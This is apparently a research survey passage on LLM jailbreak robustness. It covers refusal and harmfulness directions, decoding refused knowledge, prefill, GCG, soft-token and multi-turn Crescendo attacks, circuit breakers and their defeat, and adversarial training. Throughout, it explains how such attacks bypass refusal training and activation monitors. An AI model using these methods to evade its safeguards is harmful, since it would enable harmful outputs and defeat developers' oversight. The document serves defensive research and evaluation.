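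Leaving out the template tokens after the request reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2. Refusal therefore depends partly on what the model computes at these tokens. In a chat format, soft tokens or end-of-sequence tokens added to a request come just before the template tokens, so the added tokens can influence whether the model refuses even though the request itself is unchanged.

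For an activation $h$, the team measured

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of one group of requests at the same position and layer. The informative cases are the model's mistakes. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had accepted looked like other harmful requests, and harmless ones that it had refused looked harmless. At the last template token this was reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them. The first position therefore seems to track harm and the second refusal. This part of the evidence is correlational.

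For a causal test, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position. On Llama 2, its average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. They then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

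The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word the model might use to refuse. If the refusal direction makes "No" more likely, it could hide a change in judgement. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmful requests has the same problem in reverse, because this tends to produce "Certainly". A cleaner test would use neutral answers, such as two letters whose meanings the researchers swap between trials.

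The team also applied the scores to successful jailbreaks. With optimised suffixes and jailbreak templates, the refusal score was generally negative, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. A detector based only on the harmfulness score caught 100% of successful suffix attacks on Llama 2, 91.0% on Llama 3 and 100% on Qwen2, but only 42–75% of the persuasion attacks. So a suffix can apparently stop a model from refusing while its activations still represent the request as harmful. This evidence is correlational, since the team did not change the harmfulness score during an attack to test its effect.

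In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a suffix cannot change a harmfulness score read at the request's original last token. The result is therefore informative only if the score was read at the end of the suffix, which is presumably what the team means by the last token of the user's instruction.

The same reasoning applies to appended soft tokens and end-of-sequence tokens. They can't erase the signs of harm at the request's own tokens, but they can affect whether later tokens use those signs. Noise and learned changes to the request's own vectors could erase the signs, but it is not known whether they do. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal also complicates the end-of-sequence boundary account, because a map that appears to separate harmful from harmless requests may instead separate refused from accepted ones.

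Further training also seems to leave the representation of harm largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

### Decoding refused answers

A model may recognise a harmful request and still lack the information to answer it. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations contain the refused information. They asked three small chat models for numbers that the models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people.

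The experiment had three steps:

1. Jailbreak the model, either with five made-up examples or with a role-play prompt, and record the number it gives for each subject.
2. Show the model only the sentence "This document describes", followed by the subject, and record the activation at the last token.
3. Fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, to predict the answer from step 1, and test it on subjects that it has not seen.

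If each row of $A$ is the activation for one subject and $y$ contains the jailbroken answers, the probe's weights are

$$\hat w=(A^{\top}A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}y$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights and so limits overfitting.

For occupations, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was around 0.7 for most questions on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 0.7 means the probe accounts for about half of the variation. The smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's accuracy, because they come from the best layer for each question, apparently chosen by the same test score.

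The neutral sentence in step 2 is an important control because it contains no jailbreak and doesn't mention IQ, so the activation can't have picked up the answer from the prompt. As a second control, Shrivastava and Holtzman fitted probes to the pretrained versions of the models, which had no refusal training, and used them unchanged on the chat versions. For many questions, especially about countries, these probes predicted the chat models' jailbroken answers about as well as the original probes did, but they often failed for political leaders and invented people. Successful transfer is good evidence that chat training left the relevant information in place.

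Neither control shows that the probe reads a stored answer. An activation for "surgeon" presumably contains information about education and income. A probe trained on hundreds of occupations could learn to combine these into an estimate of IQ, even if the model had never computed one. Repeating the experiment with activations from a different model would help. If these predicted the answers equally well, the probe would be relying on general facts about occupations rather than anything specific to the model that produced the answers.

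The jailbroken model may well do something similar, building a number from the same general facts when asked. Probes fitted to activations from the jailbreak prompts themselves gave some support for this. With the made-up examples, correlations rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case, so part of the answer may form only when someone asks the question.

A third test asked the jailbroken models which of two subjects ranked higher, for up to 15,000 pairs per question. The rankings agreed with the probe's predictions, with rank correlations above 0.7 for occupations' IQ and share of women. This suggests that the models use related information when they make comparisons, but the evidence is correlational. A causal test would change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers changed too.

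The models also did not withhold all of this information. The larger Gemma refused the IQ question for 80% of occupations but the question about women for only 10%. The study used the models' own answers as labels, without checking whether they were true. It therefore shows only that activations computed without a jailbreak can predict some of what the jailbreak elicits. This makes it less likely that the attack supplies the content, but the study predicted numbers, which is very different from recovering a correct set of instructions.

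### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues looked for refusal in a model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. At the $k$-th token of a reply $y$ to a request $x$, it is

$$D_k=\sum_{v}p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

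where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the aligned and pretrained models give identical probabilities, and grows as they diverge. Suppose the aligned model begins with "I" 99% of the time and the pretrained one 10% of the time. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities at a later token are 50% and 45%, it is only about 0.005.

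Their finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens is based on this measure, and it held for both Llama 2 and Gemma on harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5. The measure shows where the aligned and pretrained models differ but doesn't establish causation. Chat training also changes how models begin harmless replies, so some of the early difference may have nothing to do with safety.

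Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a causal test. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its probabilities changed most at the first tokens. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest. The final rate was 4.6%, against 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, so protecting mainly the first few tokens was enough to preserve most refusals.

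Shallow refusal explains why an attack can succeed by optimizing for an affirmative opening that contains no harmful content. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the ones before it, so training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. When soft tokens or a GCG suffix raise that probability again, the model continues much as a pretrained model would.

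### Training models to return to refusal

If refusal is too shallow, the obvious repair is to train the model to refuse later in a reply as well. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples that combine a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and must continue with the refusal:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

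Half the time $k$ is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model to keep its original replies $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The KL divergence at later tokens rose substantially, and several attacks succeeded less often.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
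| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the team's 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the team's 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general helpfulness score against a fixed reference model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deepening refusal made GCG less effective, which is causal evidence that shallow refusal contributes to the attack's success. But GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of requests with its usual short target, and an attacker who knew about the repair could try a longer target. The repaired model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

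*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) later tested a much longer opening, giving a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The original model then refused at most 1.3% of the time, while a version with the deeper training refused 47–61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. That is a large improvement, but far from the near-complete protection that Qi and colleagues measured with openings of up to 40 tokens. The deeper training seems to teach refusal mainly at the depths it covers. The test looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a model that changed the subject would have counted as a failure.

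Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that supplying the opening of a model's response was consistently effective against all the major families of current open-weight models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes genuinely deep alignment as an open challenge.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training: inserting the template tokens that normally open the model's turn while it was writing a harmful answer. Models with good safety training then refused more than 95% of the time at most depths into the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, but with the inserted tokens it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. A linear probe on the activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations with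 over 99.5% accuracy, much better than a probe on the last ordinary token of the reply.

The probe result is correlational, and a model could represent the subject of a text accurately without using that information to refuse. But inserting the tokens is an intervention, and it shows that a few added tokens can restore refusal as well as remove it. This probably works because the template tokens start a new reply, which returns the model to the position where its training made refusal most likely, now with several hundred tokens of harmful text in its context.

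## Circuit breakers under a stronger embedding attack

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed circuit breakers, a defence that makes a harmful reply incoherent, whereas inserted template tokens stop the reply by starting a new one. Under an embedding attack, Llama 3 with circuit breakers gave harmful replies to 9.6% of requests, compared with 80.4% for the original model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) then improved the attack and reported success on every request. This result bears on whether the defence had removed the model's ability to give harmful answers or only stopped a weak attack from eliciting them.

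### Representation rerouting

Refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins, so an attack that gets past the opening can still reach the model's other abilities. Zou and colleagues therefore changed the activations that occur while a model processes harmful text, a method they call representation rerouting. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activations for a text $x$ at a chosen layer, and $h'(x)$ those of the copy in training. For harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

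$$\mathcal L_s=\max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\,h'(x_s))\big)$$

Training turns the new activations away from the old ones until they are perpendicular, where the cosine is 0, and the maximum with zero means there is no reward for turning them further. For ordinary text $x_r$, a second loss penalises any change:

$$\mathcal L_r=\|h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\|_2$$

At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal L_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal L_r$$

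where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Nearly all the weight is on rerouting at the start, and the two losses count equally by the end.

The rerouting loss pushes activations away from their original direction but does not specify a new one. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to the original. This may be why a model with circuit breakers often produces gibberish instead of a refusal.

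Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful text that an uncensored model had written and that contained no attack strings. A harmful request would have produced refusal activations in a model that already refuses, so they removed the requests and kept the harmful replies. Training therefore covered the activations that occur after refusal has failed. They argue that a defender needn't anticipate particular attacks, because the internal states behind a harmful reply don't depend on the attack that elicited it. Much of the later evidence against circuit breakers challenges this assumption.

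The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Mistral.

| Attack | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Mistral | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
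| Agreeable opening supplied | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Soft tokens | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

The side effects seemed small. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%, and Llama 3 refused 6.2% of 500 ordinary requests, up from 2.2%.

On the defended Mistral, though, rewriting the request worked more often than soft tokens did (23.3% against 15.7%). An attacker who can insert arbitrary vectors into the input can also insert the vectors of ordinary text, so the best possible embedding attack is at least as strong as the best text attack. The soft-token optimiser must therefore have missed inputs that would have worked.

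### The re-evaluation

Schwinn and Geisler were suspicious for a related reason, which was that unrestricted attacks on continuous inputs should succeed every time in other fields. They found that the original attack was very sensitive to its step size, and that the defended models gave the agreeable opening and then repeated meaningless filler. They used a better optimiser and starting point, and then also scored up to 20 replies per request.

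| Embedding attack on models with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Better optimiser and starting point | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| The same, any of up to 20 replies | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the best evidence that the original test underestimated the attack, because the improvement there doesn't come from extra replies.

The 100% success rate is harder to interpret. In a manual check of 20 replies, Schwinn and Geisler found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, and among 20 that it had counted as harmless, they found three harmful ones. They conclude that the judge probably doesn't overstate the success rate. This is reasonable for single replies, but false alarms add up over 20 replies to the same request. If the judge flagged 5% of harmless replies, false alarms alone would still have left about a third of the remaining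 requests unbroken, so genuine successes probably account for part of the rise to 100%. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which Schwinn co-wrote, adds that circuit breakers may make judging less reliable because they lead models to produce nonsensical text.

The improved attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, again with up to 20 replies. Schwinn and Geisler don't report single-reply rates for those models, so it is unclear how much protection the 52–57% represents. Still, a defence that fails on half of requests with one reply each doesn't withstand unrestricted changes to the input. Zou and colleagues described their method as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. These results suggest that much of that ability remained, although the judge didn't check whether the answers were correct.

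Both teams call this threat model unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler specifically mean for proprietary models, and consider the attack mostly relevant to open-weight ones. They still recommend it as a sanity check, because researchers should doubt a test in which a model appears highly robust to an unrestricted attack.

Someone with an open-weight model can also fine-tune it, which may work better. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, attacked 21 open-weight models, including the published circuit-breaker version of Llama 3, with eight kinds of fine-tuning and an embedding attack. Every model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, even excluding attacks that cut general ability by more than 10%. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the embedding attack raised harmfulness comparatively little. This is consistent with the 100% figure,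 which is the share of requests that succeed at least once in 20 tries, because Hossain and colleagues report an average harmfulness score.

### Text attacks since the re-evaluation

The embedding results don't show whether circuit breakers help against text attacks, but circuit breakers clearly help against standard GCG suffixes. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, retrained circuit breakers on Llama 3 and Mistral. Suffixes optimised on the defended models succeeded on 0% and 2% of requests, respectively, and suffixes optimised on other models succeeded on 0% and 1%.

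GCG's usual target, an agreeable opening, is badly suited to attacking circuit breakers. A model with circuit breakers can give that opening and then break down, so an attack that optimises only for the opening can reach its target and still get nothing useful. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded the attack when the model's own sampled replies were harmful. This raised success against the circuit-breaker Llama 3 from 2% to 23% on 200 requests. The abstract gives a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which the attack had already worked against the undefended model, so it isn't comparable with the 2%. The same judge guided the attack and scored it, which could inflate the results, although Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic errors in a random sample of replies.

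Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attack prompts from feedback on earlier ones. The attack reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, and the team checked the successes by hand. They assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, so the result shows that text can defeat the defence but not how little computation this takes. They argue that the defence failed because training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, but this explanation fits circuit breakers poorly because the harmful training text contained no attack strings.

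Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) offer a more convincing explanation in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocent questions and moves gradually towards a harmful goal. On the circuit-breaker Llama 3, 54.2% of automated attempts succeeded, slightly below the rate on the original model. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, where the average success rate was 3.8%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Crescendo had up to ten turns and ten retries per attempt, and its automatic scores sometimes differed from the researchers' own judgements of success.

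To see why Crescendo worked, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the model's activations on harmful and harmless text. It was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples. They applied it to the final harmful replies from five conversations. As they included more of the conversation before each reply, the classifier generally marked fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, even though the reply was unchanged. A harmful answer in an innocent-looking context apparently produces activations that the circuit breaker wasn't trained to reroute. Putting the whole conversation into a single message gave nearly identical results, so the context seems to matter more than the number of turns.

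This evidence is correlational and comes from only five conversations, but it agrees with Zou and colleagues' own finding that protection against a category of harm depended largely on how close the training examples were to it. The internal states behind a harmful reply evidently depend on how the attacker elicits it. Circuit breakers still help against many existing single-turn text attacks, but offer little protection against attackers who adapt to them or spread the attack over a conversation.

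### Gibberish in reply to harmless requests

Circuit breakers can also trigger when they shouldn't. Wertheizer and colleagues found that their retrained versions gave garbled replies to 77.1% of harmless requests on Llama 3 and 22.1% on Mistral. Counting only refusals would make this damage look like an improvement on Llama 3, where the refusal rate on these requests fell by 48.6 percentage points, presumably because gibberish doesn't count as a refusal. The score on a standard test of chat quality fell by only 0.18 points on a ten-point scale.

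The 77.1% is far above the 6.2% that Zou and colleagues reported, even though they also counted incoherent replies as refusals. The difference is probably mainly because Wertheizer and colleagues used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while Zou and colleagues used ordinary conversations. The published models may also behave better than the retrained ones, and Wertheizer and colleagues were comparing circuit breakers with their own defence. That defence produced no garbled replies in the same test, but an embedding attack still succeeded 40–88% of the time on the two largest models they protected with it.

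### What a sound robustness test requires

A useful first check is whether the results are consistent. An attack with more access to the model should do at least as well as one with less, and an unrestricted embedding attack should succeed almost every time on an undefended model. If it doesn't, its failure against a defended model is little evidence that the defense works.

Researchers also need to adapt the attack to the defence and try hard to make it work. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In one comparison, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try. For automated attacks, Hossain and colleagues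 searched over 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, which makes it less likely that a model will seem robust only because the step size was badly chosen.

The same applies to monitors, such as the classifier Zou and colleagues also tested, which reads the activations and stops a harmful reply. It held the embedding attack to a 12.2% success rate on Llama 3, nearly as low as circuit breakers did, but the attack wasn't designed to evade it. *Revisiting JBShield* describes attacks that optimise for both a harmful reply and harmless-looking activations, which bypass several defences that rely on activations.

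A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how successes were counted. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the rate can drop sharply when an attack prompt has to succeed repeatedly instead of once. A prompt that works half the time has a 0.1% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Reporting both the single-reply rate and the rate for many replies would make results like the 52% and the 100% much easier to compare.

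Automatic judges need checking on the defended model's own replies. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) compared several judging methods and found that, even with the most stable one, changing the underlying language model moved the reported success rate by 12 to 28 percentage points. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful. Its remedies are to multiply the reported rate by the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful, and to collect several flagged replies per request before counting a success. Requiring several judges to agree doesn't solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. Defences can also create new kinds of misleading reply. Wertheizer and colleagues read the apparent successes against their own defence and found that some were fluent answers about invented devices and contained nothing usable.

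## Adversarial training against embedding perturbations

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks generated against it, so that it learns to resist them. Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers without any attacks, but adversarial training needs new ones throughout, because the model changes and an attack that worked at the start may soon fail. Generating text attacks that often takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used small changes to the request's embeddings instead.

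### One training step

Let $E$ be the embeddings of a harmful request, $h$ a harmful reply and $r$ a refusal. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta(h\mid E+\delta)$$

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(r\mid E+\delta^*)}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\log p_\theta(h\mid E+\delta^*)}_{\text{away}}\big]+\mathbb E\big[\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')}_{\text{utility}}\big]$$

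The inner problem searches for the perturbation $\delta^*$ that makes the harmful reply most likely, moving each token's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$. The outer problem updates the model's parameters $\theta$ so that it refuses despite the perturbation, while still giving the usual replies $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$. For the 7-billion-parameter models, $\varepsilon$ was 5–7.5% of the average embedding norm.

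With invented probabilities, one step goes like this:

1. The model reads the unchanged request and gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful reply 0.001.
2. With $\theta$ frozen, the inner search takes ten gradient steps, shortening any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$. The harmful reply now has a probability of 0.4 and the refusal 0.2.
3. With $\delta^*$ fixed, the toward loss is $-\ln 0.2\approx1.61$ and the away loss is $\ln 0.4\approx-0.92$. Each has a weight of one half, so together they contribute 0.35.
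4. The optimiser adds the utility loss and updates $\theta$. If the refusal rises to 0.6 and the harmful reply falls to 0.05, the contribution drops to $-1.24$.
5. The next batch starts a new search against the updated model.

The away loss has no lower limit, so the optimiser can keep lowering it by making an already improbable reply even less probable. In early experiments this loss tended to dominate, and the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost entirely switched off the toward and away losses once those losses passed a threshold.

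They also tried a preference version, CAPO, which has a definite target. Its loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid E+\delta^*)}{p_{\text{base}}(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(h\mid E+\delta^*)}{p_{\text{base}}(h\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the original model reading the unchanged request $x$. With $\beta=0.25$ the target gap is 2, meaning that the refusal should gain a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$ over the harmful reply. Overshooting raises the loss again. This keeps the model close enough to the original that CAPO needs no ordinary conversations in its training data.

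### Why vectors are cheaper

Continuous attacks take less compute than GCG because they follow the gradient directly and don't test candidate texts. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one attack, while CAT needs 20. Updating the model on one batch took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT.

Xhonneux and colleagues report a 299-fold saving for CAPO over R2D2 across the whole training run, and their totals imply a saving of about 708-fold for CAT. R2D2 also trained for more steps on larger batches, so the 128-fold figure is a better measure of the saving from continuous attacks.

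### What continuous training achieved

The main test used 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. PAIR is an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Simple harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 42.5% | 0% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
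| Llama 2 with CAT | 5% | 0% | 95% | 43.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Mistral with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 50.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2% |

Training against embedding perturbations clearly helped against GCG, which uses only text. The perturbations seem to be responsible, because CAPO's preference training lowered GCG's success on a small Gemma model by only 2.5 points without them, compared with 62.5 points when each example was attacked with a single gradient step. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, but the published p-value implies that they calculated it from only four models.

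CAT helped much less against PAIR on Mistral and did not help at all on Phi-3-mini. One reason may be that the harmful training requests were mostly commands. Trained models, including the R2D2 one, would refuse a request phrased as a command and accept the same request phrased politely, so they had partly learned to refuse a sentence form. For example, the R2D2 model refused to tell a story until asked politely, and it also answered a request about bombs when the request was polite.

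The harmless requests in the table are also an easy test. *MixAT* (2025) reports that a published CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5% of them but only 50.8% of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal. The original Zephyr answered 98.8% of XSTest. MMLU scores show little of this damage because the standard test leaves out the chat format in which the model learned to refuse. When Xhonneux and colleagues restored the chat format, their Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions and the R2D2 version refused 308.

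### Perturbing deeper layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input embeddings. If $f$ is the part of the network before a chosen layer and $g$ is the part after it, the perturbed model computes $g(f(x)+\delta)$ instead of $g(f(x+\delta))$. The aim is to expose weaknesses without finding an input that triggers them (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025). Deeper layers are also thought to represent more abstract features, so a single perturbation there might reproduce the effect of many different prompts.

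*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted attack, in which $\delta$ pushes the model towards a particular harmful reply. The attack perturbs four layers at once, with a separate bound for each, and changes only the activations at the request's tokens. The last column below is for these attacks combined with attacks on the embeddings.

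| Attack on Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Original | Refusal training, no attacks | Refusal training with both kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Agreeable opening supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Most of the improvement against GCG came from refusal training alone, unlike in the Gemma experiment, which used a different loss and different data. Adding the attacks helped more against PAIR, which had succeeded more often after refusal training alone. The Llama 3 results don't separate the effects of the latent attacks from those of the embedding attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the successes their judge counted were false positives, so the true success rates may be lower.

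The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. But *MixAT* reports that a published version of the model answered only 63.6% of XSTest requests. Measured rates of excessive refusal evidently depend on the choice of requests as much as attack success rates do.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent attacks to strengthen unlearning, which gives some evidence on whether the method removes abilities. They retrained the unlearned models repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. Retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model's score after unlearning without latent attacks, and 59.9% after unlearning with them. Much of the knowledge apparently remained in both cases. The team therefore says its results support, but don't confirm, the idea that the method removes the circuitry behind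 harmful behaviour.

### Mixing text and vectors

The MixAT method starts the continuous search from a rewritten request instead of the original one. If $\mathcal R(x)$ is a set of persuasive paraphrases of the request $x$, the attacks in training come from

$$\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

where $x'+\delta$ means the embeddings of $x'$ with a small change. Half of the batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests. A paraphrase can be far from the original in embedding space, so training covers many small regions instead of one.

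*MixAT* measures the share of 40 requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeds, counting the unchanged request as an attack. This measure is sensible because an attacker needs only one method to work. The results below are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Any attack | PAIR | GCG | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 90% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 70% | 7.5% | 48.4% |
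| Latent and embedding attacks (published model) | 40% | 20% | 0% | 63.6% |
| Paraphrases only | 70% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 25% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 40.0% |

CAT protected well against GCG and not at all against PAIR, while training on paraphrases did the reverse. MixAT protected somewhat against both. But it also refused more harmless requests than any other method in the table, so its advantage over the latent method on this model (10 requests broken, compared with 16) may only mean that it refuses more often in general. The researchers could not reproduce the published latent model's results when they ran the training themselves.

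The case for MixAT is stronger on Zephyr, where it reduced the "any attack" rate to 15%, compared with 67.5% for CAT trained by the same team. The paper's text gives 12.5% instead of 15%, a difference of one request. The test used 40 requests, so the 15% rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%. The test attacks also include the kind of paraphrase that MixAT trains on, which probably makes it look more robust than it is. MixAT also answered more XSTest prompts than CAT (74% against 50%).

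Preparing all the attacks in advance with the original model, instead of generating them during training, raised the "any attack" rate on Llama 3 from 25% to 52.5%. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training lowered the rate to 15% but made training take nearly eight times as long.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, May 2026) kept these attacks but changed how training averages their losses. An example with adversarial loss $L_i$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(L_i/\tau)$, so a smaller $\tau$ concentrates training on the hardest cases. With $\tau=1$, an example with a loss of 3 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 1. This weighting cut the average attack success rate against CAPO-trained Mistral from 44.1% to 20.6%. None of the four attacks tested succeeded against one version of Llama 3, but that model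 answered only 65% of the simple harmless requests.

### Why vectors might teach a model about text

Text attacks also change the model's input vectors, but almost none of these changes are small. A model that resists every small change is therefore guaranteed to resist almost no text attacks. Two equally long embeddings at right angles are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ lengths apart, which is 28 times a bound of 5% of that length. Replacing one word therefore usually takes the input far outside the region covered in training, and adding a suffix creates positions that training did not cover. CAT's success against GCG must come from generalisation beyond that region.

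Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, explain how this could happen in a much simpler model. It is a single attention layer with no softmax, which reads $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, the attacker moves the examples' embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker changes the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ before the model embeds them, which plays the role of a text suffix. The model's error under that attack is at most

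$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, meaning the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the denominator larger and the limit on the error smaller.

Adversarial training with embedding perturbations adds a multiple of $\varepsilon^2$ to a matrix that is inverted to compute the solution, as the penalty does in ridge regression. This makes the prediction respond less to any change in the examples. A change $\Delta$ to an input becomes $W\Delta$ in the embedding space, where $W$ is the embedding matrix, so the prediction also responds less to input changes.

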